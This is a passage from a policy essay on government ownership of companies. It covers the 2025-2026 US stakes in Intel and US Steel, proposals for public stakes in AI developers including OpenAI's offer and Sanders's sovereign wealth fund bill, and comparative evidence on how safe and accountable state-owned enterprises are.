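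The existing program is more modest. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Energy Department to begin the Genesis Mission, which the White House compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The department is to connect its supercomputers and scientific data and use them to train AI models for research. In December, 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to take part, and in February 2026 the department published a list of 26 scientific challenges for the program. The order gave the department until August 2026 to show that the system could work on at least one challenge.

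The Genesis Mission reuses the Commission's laboratories, and contractors still run 16 of the Department of Energy's 17. It does not give the government ownership of any AI developer or authority over what the companies build elsewhere. The order requires the department to protect the system from hackers and vet its users, but it does not create an outside body to judge whether the models are safe. The department therefore both promotes and oversees the program, much as the Commission did with nuclear power before 1974.

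## US government shareholdings since 2025 and the proposals for AI companies

The Genesis Mission brings AI companies into government laboratories without making the government an owner. Since the summer of 2025, the Trump administration has been taking shares in companies that make steel, chips, magnets and quantum computers. Two plans from the summer of 2026 would extend this to AI developers. OpenAI offered the government a 5 percent stake, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own half of every large AI company.

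### Ten percent of Intel

On August 7, 2025, Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his investments in Chinese companies. Tan was still chief executive two weeks later, when the government agreed to become one of Intel's largest shareholders.

Under the deal described in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a report to investors, the Commerce Department would get up to 433.3 million shares, or 9.9 percent of the company, for $8.87 billion. That came to about $20.47 a share, when the market price was close to $25. The government had already promised Intel the money. About $5.7 billion was unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories, and $3.2 billion was for a program to make secure chips for the Pentagon.

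The new agreement released Intel from most of the conditions attached to the grants. It also ended the government's right to reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion grant or share in the resulting profits (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*). The government therefore gave up some of its power over what Intel builds in exchange for equity in the company.

The US government got very little control as an Intel shareholder. It has no seat on the board and no special right to information, and it must vote for the board's candidates and proposals. It may vote freely only on matters that would break its agreement with Intel, stop the company from carrying it out, or seriously harm the company's relationship with the government. The duty to vote with the board makes Intel's managers harder to overrule. If 9.9 percent of the votes always go to the board, shareholders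 who want to defeat it need about 55.5 percent of the remaining votes instead of half. Intel warned the other shareholders that they would lose influence.

One term does restrain the managers, although it doesn't bar them from selling Intel's foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. If Intel's ownership of that business falls below 51 percent within five years, the government can buy another 240.5 million Intel shares at $20 each. At the share price of late October 2026, the government would gain about $17.7 billion from this, at the expense of the other shareholders.

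The government's Intel stake has risen sharply in value. Intel's shares closed at $93.74 on October 27, 2026, which made the holding worth about $40.6 billion, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Trump’s Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies*. The unrealized gain is about $90 per American. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* notes that chip stocks rose broadly over the same period, so the government's involvement doesn't explain all of the gain. The gain is also hard to find in the government's accounts, because federal budget rules record the purchase of shares as spending and have almost no way to record what the shares are worth afterwards.

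Trump may have profited personally. Ethics filings show that accounts in his name began buying Intel shares in March 2026, months after the government's investment had pushed up the price. Roytburg reports that nobody has alleged insider trading, and that the White House says a trust run by Trump's children holds his assets. Even so, the president can help or hurt Intel through tariffs, contracts and export rules, and he now has a personal financial reason to want its share price to rise.

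### One share of US Steel

The government has a great deal of control over US Steel but no claim on its profits, the reverse of its position in Intel. In January 2025, President Biden blocked the Japanese company Nippon Steel from buying US Steel for about $15 billion, citing national security. Trump allowed the sale that June on condition that the government receive a golden share, for which it paid nothing.

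US Steel needs the government's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, transfer production or jobs abroad, cut back the investments that Nippon Steel promised, or close or idle certain plants before agreed dates. The government can also appoint one director. While Trump is president, the company's charter gives the right of consent to him by name or to someone he designates. The Treasury and Commerce departments take over that right when he leaves office.

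The administration used this power within three months. In September 2025, US Steel told about 800 workers at Granite City, Illinois, that their plant would stop processing steel slabs that November, but that they would still be paid. According to The Wall Street Journal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the chief executive by phone that Trump would use the veto. The company reversed its decision. The veto did what the administration had said it would do, and the workers and the town had good reason to be pleased. But the administration acted through a private call, much as British ministers used to press the Coal Board, and the public learned of it from a newspaper. No official had to explain why this plant deserved protection or who would pay to keep it running.

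The vetoes protect jobs and investment, but they don't cover safety. In August 2025 an explosion at US Steel's coke works in Clairton, Pennsylvania, killed two workers. Federal safety agencies were responsible for investigating it, and they would have had the same powers if the government had held no share in the company.

### Forty companies and no official list

No agency publishes a full list of the government's holdings. Ehsan reports that Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counted 40 companies in late October 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations counted 43. The totals differ partly because Cato's *Government Ownership Dashboard* leaves out deals by the Development Finance Corporation, a federal agency that Congress authorized in 2018 to buy minority stakes. Both totals include announced deals that have not been completed.

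The most detailed breakdown, the Council's tracker *Washington's Growing Portfolio* (Hillman, 2026), lists 37 deals worth $27.6 billion as of the end of July. The Commerce Department made 24 of them, and the Intel purchase accounted for about a third of the money.

Many of the newer stakes give the government no votes. On October 22, for example, the Commerce Department signed letters of intent with two fusion companies, a chip company and a minerals company, offering them $389 million in research money and asking each for a "minority, non-controlling, non-voting equity stake". Other stakes are in companies closer to AI. A plan announced that month would raise the government's holding in the chipmaker GlobalFoundries from about 3 percent to about 7 percent. Trump valued the stake at more than $2 billion, while Ehsan calculated $1.8 billion.

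Congress explicitly authorized very little of this. Of the four agencies involved, only the Development Finance Corporation has clear legal authority to own shares, and Congress designed that authority for projects such as ports in developing countries. The Commerce Department relies mainly on the CHIPS Act, which Congress wrote as a subsidy program. Intel warned investors that a court or a later government might find the whole transaction "unauthorized, void or voidable".

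The courts may never decide whether these purchases are legal, because a company that has accepted the money has little reason to sue. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* predicts that someone will sue if the president regularly demands shares in return for contracts or licenses, but that more selective deals could go unchallenged. Congress will have to pass a law if it wants to limit the purchases.

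Congress took more care in 2008, when it created a $700 billion fund to rescue the financial system. The government came to own shares in banks and carmakers, and Congress gave the fund a special inspector general, an oversight panel and regular audits. The inspector general still complained that taxpayers were not learning how the companies used the money. The current holdings have no such overseers. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, has described them as "like a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund".

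### OpenAI's offer

In early July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government a 5 percent stake. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued that a financial stake is the best way to share the benefits of AI with the public, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). OpenAI hoped other laboratories would give up similar stakes. The shares might go into Trump accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025, or something similar for all households.

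A person familiar with the talks told Axios that they were very preliminary. As of early December, neither side had announced a deal. The Commerce Department could use grant money for its Intel stake, but OpenAI had no such grants to convert, so the government would probably need an act of Congress to take a stake there. Some investors dismissed the offer as a publicity stunt. One who had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic called it a "political move" to win favor with the administration.

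OpenAI had an obvious reason to want the government's favor. That same week, the White House was deciding when the company could release GPT-5.6, its most powerful series of models, to the public. The June 2026 executive order describes government review before release as voluntary, but OpenAI was in practice waiting for permission, and Altman complained that the process was not quite "optimal". The government had also recently made Anthropic restrict access to Claude Fable 5. It influenced both releases without owning shares in either developer.

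A stake would give the government a financial interest in these decisions. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in 2026. If a review found that a new model needed three more months of safety work, and the delay lowered the company's value by 2 percent, or about $17 billion, a government with a 5 percent stake would lose about $850 million. The federal government spends roughly that much in an hour, so the money alone should not persuade an honest official to release a dangerous model.

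Politics could make the conflict much worse. Trump celebrates the rise in Intel's shares as his own achievement, and a president who did the same with OpenAI would be reluctant to announce anything that made its shares fall. If millions of children's accounts held the shares, parents would notice the fall too. If the government owned part of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, another restriction on Claude could also make the government's holding more valuable. Equal stakes in every laboratory would remove this reason to favor one over another, but the government would still gain when all of them released profitable models quickly.

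The offer would not give the public much money either. At the 5 percent annual payout Sanders proposes for his own fund, the $42.6 billion stake OpenAI offered would provide $2.1 billion a year, or about $6 for each American. Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance, suggested that the government tax the companies instead.

### Half of every large AI company

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026. It covers any company with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centers, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or large AI models. A model counts as large if its developer used at least 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. These definitions include many companies that are not frontier AI developers, such as owners of large data centers and chipmakers, very likely including Intel.

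Companies with other lines of business would have to separate their AI operations within 90 days. Google, for instance, could not keep its AI laboratory and advertising business under the same parent company. By comparison, AT&T took almost two years to break up its telephone monopoly after agreeing to do so in 1982.

Each AI company would then pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares, enough to give a public fund half of its shares. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*, a critique from a center-right think tank, gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to issue 100 more to the fund. An investor who owned 10 shares before the tax would still own 10, but her stake would fall from 10 percent to 5 percent. The company would receive no money for the new shares. If a founder keeps control through shares with extra votes, the fund would get an equal number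 of those too.

The fund would also receive one share for every share the company issued later, so raising money would dilute the private owners more. Suppose the company, which now has 200 shares, wants to sell a new investor 10 percent of the business. It would have to issue 25 shares to the investor and 25 to the fund, for a total of 250. The fund would still own half, but the original owners' portion would fall from 50 percent to 40 percent, so they would lose a fifth of their stake by selling a tenth of the company. For developers that need enormous sums for chips and data centers, this dilution could matter more in the long run than the original tax.

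The $200 million threshold would also give a young company's founders a strong reason to stop its growth or sell it before its AI sales reached that level. A company with $190 million in AI sales owes nothing, but one with $210 million owes half its shares.

### Seven commissioners

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the fund's shares. The president would appoint its seven members, with the Senate's consent, from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader for four seats, including the chair, and by the Speaker of the House for the other three. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office calls these lists bipartisan in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. But the bill would require only that, for five of the seats, the leaders consult senior members of both parties on the relevant committee, and they could ignore the advice. If one party held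 the White House and both chambers, only a limit of four commissioners from any party would prevent it from filling every seat with its own members.

The rules on conflicts of interest would be stricter than any France had for the officials who moved between the Treasury and the banks. Commissioners could not own shares in AI companies or have worked for one in the previous two years, and they could not take a job with one for five years after leaving. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter.

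The fund would also choose as many of each company's directors as its shares allowed. With exactly half the votes, it could block any proposal that needed a majority, and it could pass almost anything with the support of just one other shareholder.

Directors normally have a duty to the company and all its shareholders, who can sue if a director sacrifices their interests. The fund's directors would instead promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even if this harmed the company. Shareholders could not sue these directors or challenge a board decision for advancing those goals.

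If an engineer found that a new model could help someone make a pathogen, this protection would let the fund's directors vote to hold the model back without worrying about a lawsuit over lost profits. But the five goals are so broad that a director could justify almost any decision by one of them. A director could defend keeping an unneeded data center open as promoting worker welfare, or closing it as helping the environment. The bill creates no inspectors or separate safety regulator, so the commission could stop unsafe work only through its votes and its directors, who might not hear about the pathogen result in time.

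### Where the thousand dollars comes from

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations, and says that an annual payout of 5 percent, or $350 billion, could give every American more than $1,000. Split among about 342 million people, that payout would be $1,023 each.

The fund would have difficulty raising $350 billion in cash. Under the bill, a payout must not require the fund to sell its shares, so the money would have to come mainly from dividends. Because private shareholders would own the other half of each company and receive the same dividend per share, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, or 5 percent of their total value. Technology companies usually pay much less than that, and young ones often pay nothing. If dividends came to 1 percent, each American would receive about $200. The commission might be able to sell some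 shares voluntarily, but every sale would reduce the control that Sanders wants.

Congress would also have to approve the payments each year, and could spend the money on health care, education or housing instead of checks. Sanders compares the fund to Alaska's, which pays residents from the state's oil wealth. Even that payment fell from $3,284 per person in 2022 to $1,312 the next year.

Sanders's office says the companies would bear the losses if their value fell. Taxpayers would not have paid for the shares, but the fund would own half of each company and would lose as much as the private shareholders, just when unemployment from an AI crash might make people need the money most. The bill prohibits using the fund to rescue a failing AI company, which is a sensible attempt to avoid a soft budget constraint. But Congress could still pay for a rescue from the ordinary budget, and might feel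 more pressure to do so if the public owned half the shares.

Sanders's bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). If it has not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will expire and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

### Who could fire the commissioners

Sanders's bill would let the president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Congress set the same limit for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914 and the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946. Eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill, the Supreme Court struck down the limit on removing FTC commissioners.

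In March 2025, Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners without claiming that either had done anything wrong, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices sided with Trump. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to remove the officials who exercise it. He presented this as public control, since voters can remove a president but not a commissioner. The dissenters, led by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, objected that the decision upset more than a century of law and practice.

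The Court did not rule on every commission. On the same day, it upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal without cause, citing the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), an agency clearly exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases or sues on the government's behalf.

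Sanders's commission would do none of these things. It would acquire half a company by law and then use its votes to pursue goals set by Congress against the wishes of the other owners. A pension fund doesn't do this, though the commission's lawyers could argue that it only votes shares, as a pension fund does. The Court described executive power as carrying out a mandate from Congress against private parties, which fits the commission's work quite well. The commission would also be part of the Treasury, and it has no long history like the Federal Reserve's. The president could probably remove its members at will.

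A president could then fire any commissioner who voted to delay a favored company's model. The replacement would have to come from a congressional list, but the president could leave the seat empty for a while. The bill sets no quorum, the minimum number of members needed for a decision, so three loyal commissioners might be able to vote shares worth trillions of dollars. The bill's breakup of the technology companies would face a similar problem, because the FTC would be in charge of it.

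Congress could make a takeover of the commission harder through quorum rules and supermajority votes, which the Congressional Research Service suggests and the Court has not questioned. If the commission needed five votes to act, for example, the four members from the president's party would need one from outside it. The president could still disable the commission by firing the other three members, since the remaining four could not act. The fund's shares would then go unvoted, leaving the private shareholders to run the companies.

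### Favors and common ownership

Critics of these plans predict cronyism, in which companies prosper through their friends in government, and the recent shareholdings give them evidence. Washington chose the companies without a common procedure, Trump personally holds the veto at US Steel, and accounts in his name have bought Intel shares. The Cato Institute's *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* argues that Intel's share price does not vindicate the purchase, because the purchase led to a rush of further deals on doubtful legal authority. David Sherman, of the cloud computing company io.net, told Axios that a government stake in OpenAI would act as a "stamp of approval" for one company while others struggled to get chips.

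Sanders's supporters can reply that his bill takes the same share of every large company, so officials would not choose which ones to favor. It would also replace unpublished decisions with a public voting record and ban commissioners from owning AI stocks. These are improvements on current practice, but they would apply only to the commission. A president would still control export licenses, defense contracts and the review of new models, and could now dismiss the commissioners.

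Treating every company alike creates the other problem, which economists call common ownership. Suppose OpenAI could earn $100 million more by cutting its prices, and that Anthropic would lose $150 million as customers left. Shareholders who owned only OpenAI would want the price cut. A fund that owned half of each company would gain $50 million and lose $75 million, so it would want OpenAI to keep its prices high. In a 2018 study of American airlines, José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated that common ownership by large investment funds had raised fares by 3 to 7 percent. Other economists have disputed the finding, and those funds held stakes much smaller than 50 percent.

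The same reasoning could also favor safety. If OpenAI released a model before it finished testing to take customers from Anthropic, much of its gain would be Anthropic's loss, so a shareholder in both would have less reason to encourage such a race. Sanders says the public must be able to slow AI down, and common ownership could be one way to do that.

His bill may prevent it because, to protect competition, it forbids the commission from voting its shares in any way that has the effect of coordinating how rival companies compete. Release timing is one of the main ways AI companies compete. If the commission's directors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all voted to delay models with a dangerous new ability, a company or one of its investors could sue to stop them. The commission might win by arguing that it had judged each model separately, but it could not safely tell any of the three companies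 that the other two would wait.

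## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Six of the seven cases have had at least one serious failure, while Washington's recent shareholdings are too new to have had one. The table gives short answers to the four questions. For Crédit Lyonnais, "unsafe work" means reckless lending.

| Case | Who could overrule the managers? | Who could stop unsafe work? | Who received the gains? | What happened after a failure? |
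|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet ministries | Party leaders, if they heard of the problem | Nobody independent; the nuclear inspectorate long belonged to the reactor's own ministry | Managers, through bonuses and later ownership | Fast repairs, prison for station staff, and years of false explanations |
| British Coal Board | The minister, usually in private | Inspectors underground; nobody for waste tips | Coal users, through low prices; former owners, through bonds | An honest inquiry in ten months, no dismissals, and a bill for the victims' fund |
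| Crédit Lyonnais | The full cabinet | A banking regulator on which the Treasury had a seat | Borrowers, then advisers on the cleanup | A new post for the chairman, then dismissal; taxpayers covered the losses |
| Statoil, now Equinor | The board, under pressure from Parliament | A safety regulator outside the oil ministry (since 2004) and workers' representatives | The public, mostly through taxes and direct shares in oil fields | Resignations over a refinery and a bribe, but none over much larger American losses |
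| Chinese state firms | The Communist Party | For railways, the ministry itself until 2013, then a lower-ranking regulator | The firms, and some officials' families and friends | Prison for some leaders, and as much information as the party chose to release |
| US nuclear weapons plants | The president, and a congressional committee working in secret | The agency that owned them; since 1988 a safety board can advise | Contractors, who took little financial risk | Decades of secrecy, a corporate fine, and a cleanup at public expense |
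| US shareholdings since 2025 | The president at US Steel; the government has almost no say at Intel | The same regulators as before | The government, on paper, and Intel's other shareholders, including accounts in the president's name | No serious test yet |

In every case except Intel, where the government promised to vote with the board, some politician could overrule the managers. The managers often did as they liked anyway, because the politician had not heard about the danger or had reasons to leave them alone. The cases differed much more in who had the power to stop unsafe work. Only Norway gave it to both an outside regulator and the workers on site.

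### Five conditions and their exceptions

Accountability was usually better where the safety regulator did not report to the people running the enterprise. Norway's regulator publicly faulted Statoil, while the US Atomic Energy Commission judged the safety of its own plants. France is an exception, since EDF built most of its reactors while the inspectors still worked for ministries, and it has had no major accident. Nor did an independent regulator always stop mistakes from recurring. Statoil repeated the ones it had made at Snorre A even after the regulator had exposed them.

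An independent regulator may also have no authority over the thing that goes wrong, as happened with waste tips in Britain, bomb plants in the United States and construction contracts at Brazil's Petrobras. New regulators can have too few staff. Rothwell (1992) recalls in *Can Nuclear Power Compete* that a rapidly changing industry and a series of accidents overwhelmed the staff of America's new Nuclear Regulatory Commission in the 1970s.

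Published accounts helped most when someone could compare them with a promise, such as the budget that Norway's parliament had approved for the Mongstad refinery. There was no such budget to compare with Equinor's American losses, and nobody lost their position over them. Accounts reveal even less about physical danger. The most useful document about the tip above Aberfan was a letter from the council's deputy engineer, which the Coal Board had no duty to publish.

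Elections made managers more accountable when the opposition had something to gain by attacking them. Norway's Conservatives won votes by campaigning against Statoil's power. In Britain, by contrast, Labour had a secure majority and was certain to hold the seat that included Aberfan. French executives did favors for mayors of both left and right, and most members of the American committee on atomic energy, from either party, wanted more bombs and reactors. China, the exception, has no opposition party, yet it imprisoned senior officials and reported quickly on the Wenzhou train crash, though party leaders decided whom to punish and how much to publish. The ten-country oil study by Thurber, Hults and Heller also suggests that political competition alone is not enough, since separate regulators had worked where it was combined with capable public institutions.

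Managers can escape political control at home by expanding abroad. Butzbach and colleagues cite research on this "power escape," in which a state company with foreign partners, and sometimes the support of other governments, depends less on its owner. Two of Statoil's worst failures since 2000, the bribe in Iran and the losses in the United States, happened outside Norway.

None of the six older cases had a budget limit that always held. Norway came closest in 1985, when it began collecting much of the income from the oil fields directly, before Statoil's managers could spend it. Poorer countries have managed something similar. Jordan's electricity company received subsidies of almost 6 percent of national income in 2014, according to the International Monetary Fund's *State-Owned Enterprises* (2020). The company gradually raised its prices and found cheaper gas, while the government gave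 poorer households extra cash and stopped the subsidies from 2015.

However, a firm limit does not make an enterprise safe. The electricity quota at Chernobyl rewarded output over safety, and a manager who must stay within a strict budget is similarly tempted to postpone repairs. Loose budgets can also have benefits, as Statoil's early technical breakthroughs suggest. At Rocky Flats, taxpayers still covered the cleanup bill, but the government controlled the cost by paying the contractor for specific results.

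An owner can compare its managers with those of rival firms. Crédit Lyonnais's doubtful property loans look extreme beside those of BNP, another state-owned bank in the same market. The Coal Board had no such rival, so outsiders could not tell how much of a loss came from bad management. Markiewicz, Rose and Wolfram, in *Do Markets Reduce Costs?*, found a similar effect in American electricity. Publicly owned power plants, which the market reforms of the period hardly affected, improved their efficiency least, while investor-owned plants in states that introduced competition improved most. EDF is an exception here too, because it ran a large reactor fleet well for decades as a national monopoly. Rivals can also share an owner, as the bomb laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore did.

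Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, so seven cases cannot show which condition matters most. Several of the seven are also famous because they went wrong. Studies of thousands of ordinary facilities avoid both problems, although they measure less dramatic outcomes than a reactor explosion.

### Do public owners break more rules?

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares public and private facilities that do the same job under the same law. It covers 3,102 American power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. It controls for past violations, local poverty and unemployment, differences between states, and features such as a utility's size and water source.

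The public facilities did somewhat worse. In an average year, about 11 in every 100 power plants and hospitals were breaking some clean-air rule, and public ownership added roughly one more. Regulators classed 5 in every 100 as high-priority violators, and public ownership added about one more there too. Public water utilities had 14 percent more health violations, such as too much of a contaminant, or one extra per utility every 50 years. They had 29 percent more monitoring violations, such as missed tests, or one extra per utility every five or six years.

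The evidence that regulators go easy on public bodies is weaker. They were about 20 percent less likely to fine a public power plant or hospital that had broken the rules than a private one. But they were only about 1 percent less likely to punish such public facilities at all, and 3 percent less likely to take formal action against a public water utility, and neither difference was statistically significant. The gap in clean-air compliance was also no longer significant when Konisky and Teodoro included every kind of facility that reports to the federal government.

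The proposed explanation is political. A private water company can ask its price regulator for permission to raise bills to pay for a new treatment plant, whereas a city utility needs politicians to approve the increase. If the city utility breaks the rules, a fine falls on the residents the law protects, and the regulator can hardly shut down the town's only water supply.

A legislature may also exempt a public body from the law. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity company, lost a series of court decisions over its Tellico Dam and then won an exemption from Congress. The political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal had warned in 1977 that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible". Butzbach and colleagues cite later work that calls the result an "impunity effect", in which state companies are freer than private ones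 to ignore the law.

Research on water pollution points partly the other way. Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson's *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ* (University of Kansas) covers 2,515 large facilities in six states from 1997 to 2016. Government facilities committed fewer violations after regulators penalized them, but penalties had no detectable effect on private facilities.

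Regulators also penalized city sewage plants more often than private facilities. The city plants exceeded their pollution limits more often, apparently for reasons partly beyond their managers' control, but they were more careful about reporting violations. Other government facilities, such as hospitals and power plants, exceeded their limits less often than private ones, although regulators also gave them less attention.

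Public ownership therefore seems to make some violations modestly more likely, but the kind of facility may matter as much as its owner. Regulators also have more influence over public bodies than Wilson and Rachal feared, at least over sewage plants that can't rely on Congress to protect them.

### Reactors under new owners

Nuclear power resembles AI more closely than water supply does, because the worst accidents are rare and extremely damaging. Around 2000, American utilities sold roughly half the country's reactors to companies that charged market prices for electricity. Some policymakers feared the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

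Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared how safety changed at the reactors that were sold and at those that were not, to separate the effect of the sales from changes common to both groups. She found that safety at the sold reactors had, if anything, improved. They had fewer fires, fewer malfunctions that forced a sudden change in power, and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. They also produced more electricity.

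The sellers of these reactors were investor-owned utilities whose prices regulators controlled (Karney 2019, *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation*). Hausman's study therefore compares two kinds of private owner, and bears on nationalization only by testing whether a stronger profit motive makes a dangerous plant less safe.

The profit motive may have helped because a reactor that shuts down earns nothing. If a reactor produces 1,000 megawatt-hours of electricity an hour at an operating profit of $30 each, its owner loses $720,000 for every day it stands idle, and so has good reason to maintain it properly. Hausman cautions that this incentive relies on a strict regulator with the power to close an unsafe plant, and that her data cannot measure the risk of a catastrophe directly. An owner that expected to close a reactor for good might also skip repairs.

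Even the modest improvement is in doubt. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) reexamined the sudden shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods. The effect became much smaller and was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman replied in *Comment* (2019). The safest reading is that selling reactors to more profit-driven companies did no visible harm under a strict regulator.

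International figures compare state and private owners on reliability, not safety. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson 2019) compiles data on 592 reactors. Between 2009 and 2018, Chinese reactors lost 0.9 percent of their possible output to equipment failures and other unplanned problems within the managers' control, and South Korean reactors lost 1.5 percent. American reactors, most of them private, lost 1.9 percent. The figure was 8.9 percent in France and 13.3 percent in Britain, where France's state-controlled EDF had bought most of the reactors in 2009.

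State-owned fleets were therefore among both the most and the least reliable. Most of Britain's reactors had an unusual gas-cooled design, so EDF's management does not fully explain their record. The figures come from the reactors' owners or their governments, and a state that owns reactors has some interest in reporting good results.

Reorganizing a state company can improve its performance even if the owner stays the same. Benson cites a study of Indian states that moved their coal-fired power plants from the general electricity company into separate state-owned companies. Unplanned outages fell by 25 percent, perhaps because poor results are harder to hide in a company that only generates electricity.

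### Corruption and performance

Financial studies cover far more companies. The IMF compared about 969,000 companies in 109 countries, including 15,000 that were majority state-owned and 4,000 in which the state held a minority stake. Private companies had about three times the sales per worker of majority state-owned companies. The gap was smaller for companies with a minority state stake.

Most of the productivity gap between state and private companies depended on the country. State companies were about a third as productive as private ones where people perceived a lot of corruption, but only 7 percent less productive where corruption was well controlled. Even in the better-governed countries, state companies' return on shareholders' money was about 4 percentage points lower than private companies'. Governments there also tend to own electricity and transport companies rather than factories,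 and state companies usually do relatively well in electricity and transport.

*Governance and State-Owned Enterprises* (Baum, Hackney and colleagues, 2019) largely avoided that last problem by comparing companies only in mining, energy, water and transport. Its data covered state companies in 88 countries between 2000 and 2016. Where corruption was low, state companies were as productive as private ones and had similar labor costs. The evidence on profits was more mixed. Companies also did better in countries with more transparent public finances, and the difference was greater for state companies.

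Even companies from countries with good reputations sometimes pay bribes. Telia, a telephone company partly owned by the Swedish and Finnish governments, paid bribes in Uzbekistan for contracts that brought in more than $2.5 billion. As with Statoil's payments in Iran, American law applied because the company had shares listed in New York. Telia agreed to pay about $1 billion. In an OECD survey that Baum and colleagues cite, 42 percent of respondents from state enterprises reported corruption or other irregular practices at their company in the previous three years.

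Many economists conclude that governments should sell state-owned companies. *From State to Market* (Megginson and Netter, 2001), a survey of research on privatization, concluded that it "works" in most settings, meaning that companies become more efficient and profitable. The main exceptions were in Russia and other former Soviet republics, where the average gain was too small to distinguish from zero. This fits Russia's 1995 auctions, which handed valuable companies to well-connected banks. Where institutions are weak, privatization can put the same people, or their friends, in charge with no one to check them.

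### The OECD's rules for state owners

The OECD's Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises, revised in 2024, are the current international statement of good practice. They are recommendations that no court enforces.

Under the guidelines, a government should explain publicly why it owns each company and review the reasons regularly. It should set the company's broad goals, then leave daily operations to an independent board without ministers on it. A single ownership office, separate from the industry's regulators, should preferably hold the shares. State companies should follow the same laws as private competitors, publish externally audited accounts, and disclose what any public-service duties cost. The government should also publish an annual report on all the companies it owns. The 2024 edition includes a new chapter on sustainability.

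Among the seven cases, Norway comes closest to these rules, though Equinor followed most of them and still lost billions in the United States. The recent American shareholdings fall far short, since no agency publishes a full list and the president personally holds the veto at US Steel. The rules would also have forbidden much of the private pressure British ministers put on the Coal Board to hold down prices. But they mainly cover how to run a company, and they largely leave the question of who can stop dangerous work to each industry's regulator.

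Evidence that such reforms improve companies is encouraging but hard to interpret. Baum and colleagues examined 31 countries that had promised to reform their state companies in return for IMF loans, through measures such as better audits, clearer reporting and new management rules. Each additional reform of this kind was associated with a yearly improvement in return on equity about half a percentage point larger.

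However, results improved about as much when governments didn't complete the reforms as when they did. Partial reforms may have helped, or something else in the loan programs, such as higher electricity prices, may have caused much of the improvement. The IMF also reported in 2020 that China's mergers and sales of minority stakes had not significantly improved its state companies' efficiency or governance.

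### What the statistics leave out

Comparing state-owned companies with private ones can mislead, because governments often take over companies that are failing or that they consider too important to leave to private owners. Suppose a government buys struggling companies that earn 2 percent on their capital and raises this to 5 percent, while healthy private companies earn 8 percent. A comparison would then show the state companies 3 points behind, although the government had more than doubled their return. Such comparisons can also make state ownership look better than it is. Equinor's profits owe a great deal to North Sea oil, which would have made money for any competent owner.

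Governments do not choose what to sell at random either. In 1996 Britain privatized its newer reactors and kept the oldest design in a state company, so comparing public and private British reactors after that date would partly mean comparing old and new machines. Studies that follow the same company before and after a sale are better, but their results can still be biased because governments choose when to sell.

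Financial results are a poor measure of whether a company serves the public. A state railway that must sell tickets at half the market price will earn half as much revenue per worker as one charging full price, even if each worker carries as many passengers. The IMF and Baum and colleagues both acknowledge this problem, but few countries publish enough about public-service duties for researchers to correct for it. The problem would be severe for an AI developer nationalized to hold back dangerous models, since low revenue in some years could mean that it was holding them back as intended.

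Safety is also easier to measure in most of these industries than in AI. An inspector can count the bacteria in a water sample and compare the count with a legal limit, and a reactor that shuts down stops sending electricity to the grid. AI safety has no comparable unit. Testers may miss a dangerous ability because they asked the wrong questions, and a model that passes every test may still cause harm when millions of people use it in ways the testers didn't try.

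Managers in the older cases tended to neglect whatever their owners could not easily measure. Soviet factories sacrificed quality to meet the plan, and bankers at Crédit Lyonnais kept lending while their loans still looked sound in the accounts. A state-owned AI developer could count its users, revenue and new models every month, but its minister would need another way to find out whether the engineers had looked hard enough for dangers before each release.

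## Why owning an AI developer differs from owning an oil company or a railway

The minister in charge of a state AI developer would face many of the same problems as the owners of coal mines and oil companies, because those problems come from how people behave in large organizations. Other lessons from those industries depend on what the enterprise owned. Unlike AI models, coal seams, railway tracks and oil fields stay in one place, keep their value for decades and cannot do a civil servant's job.

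### The comparison with oil

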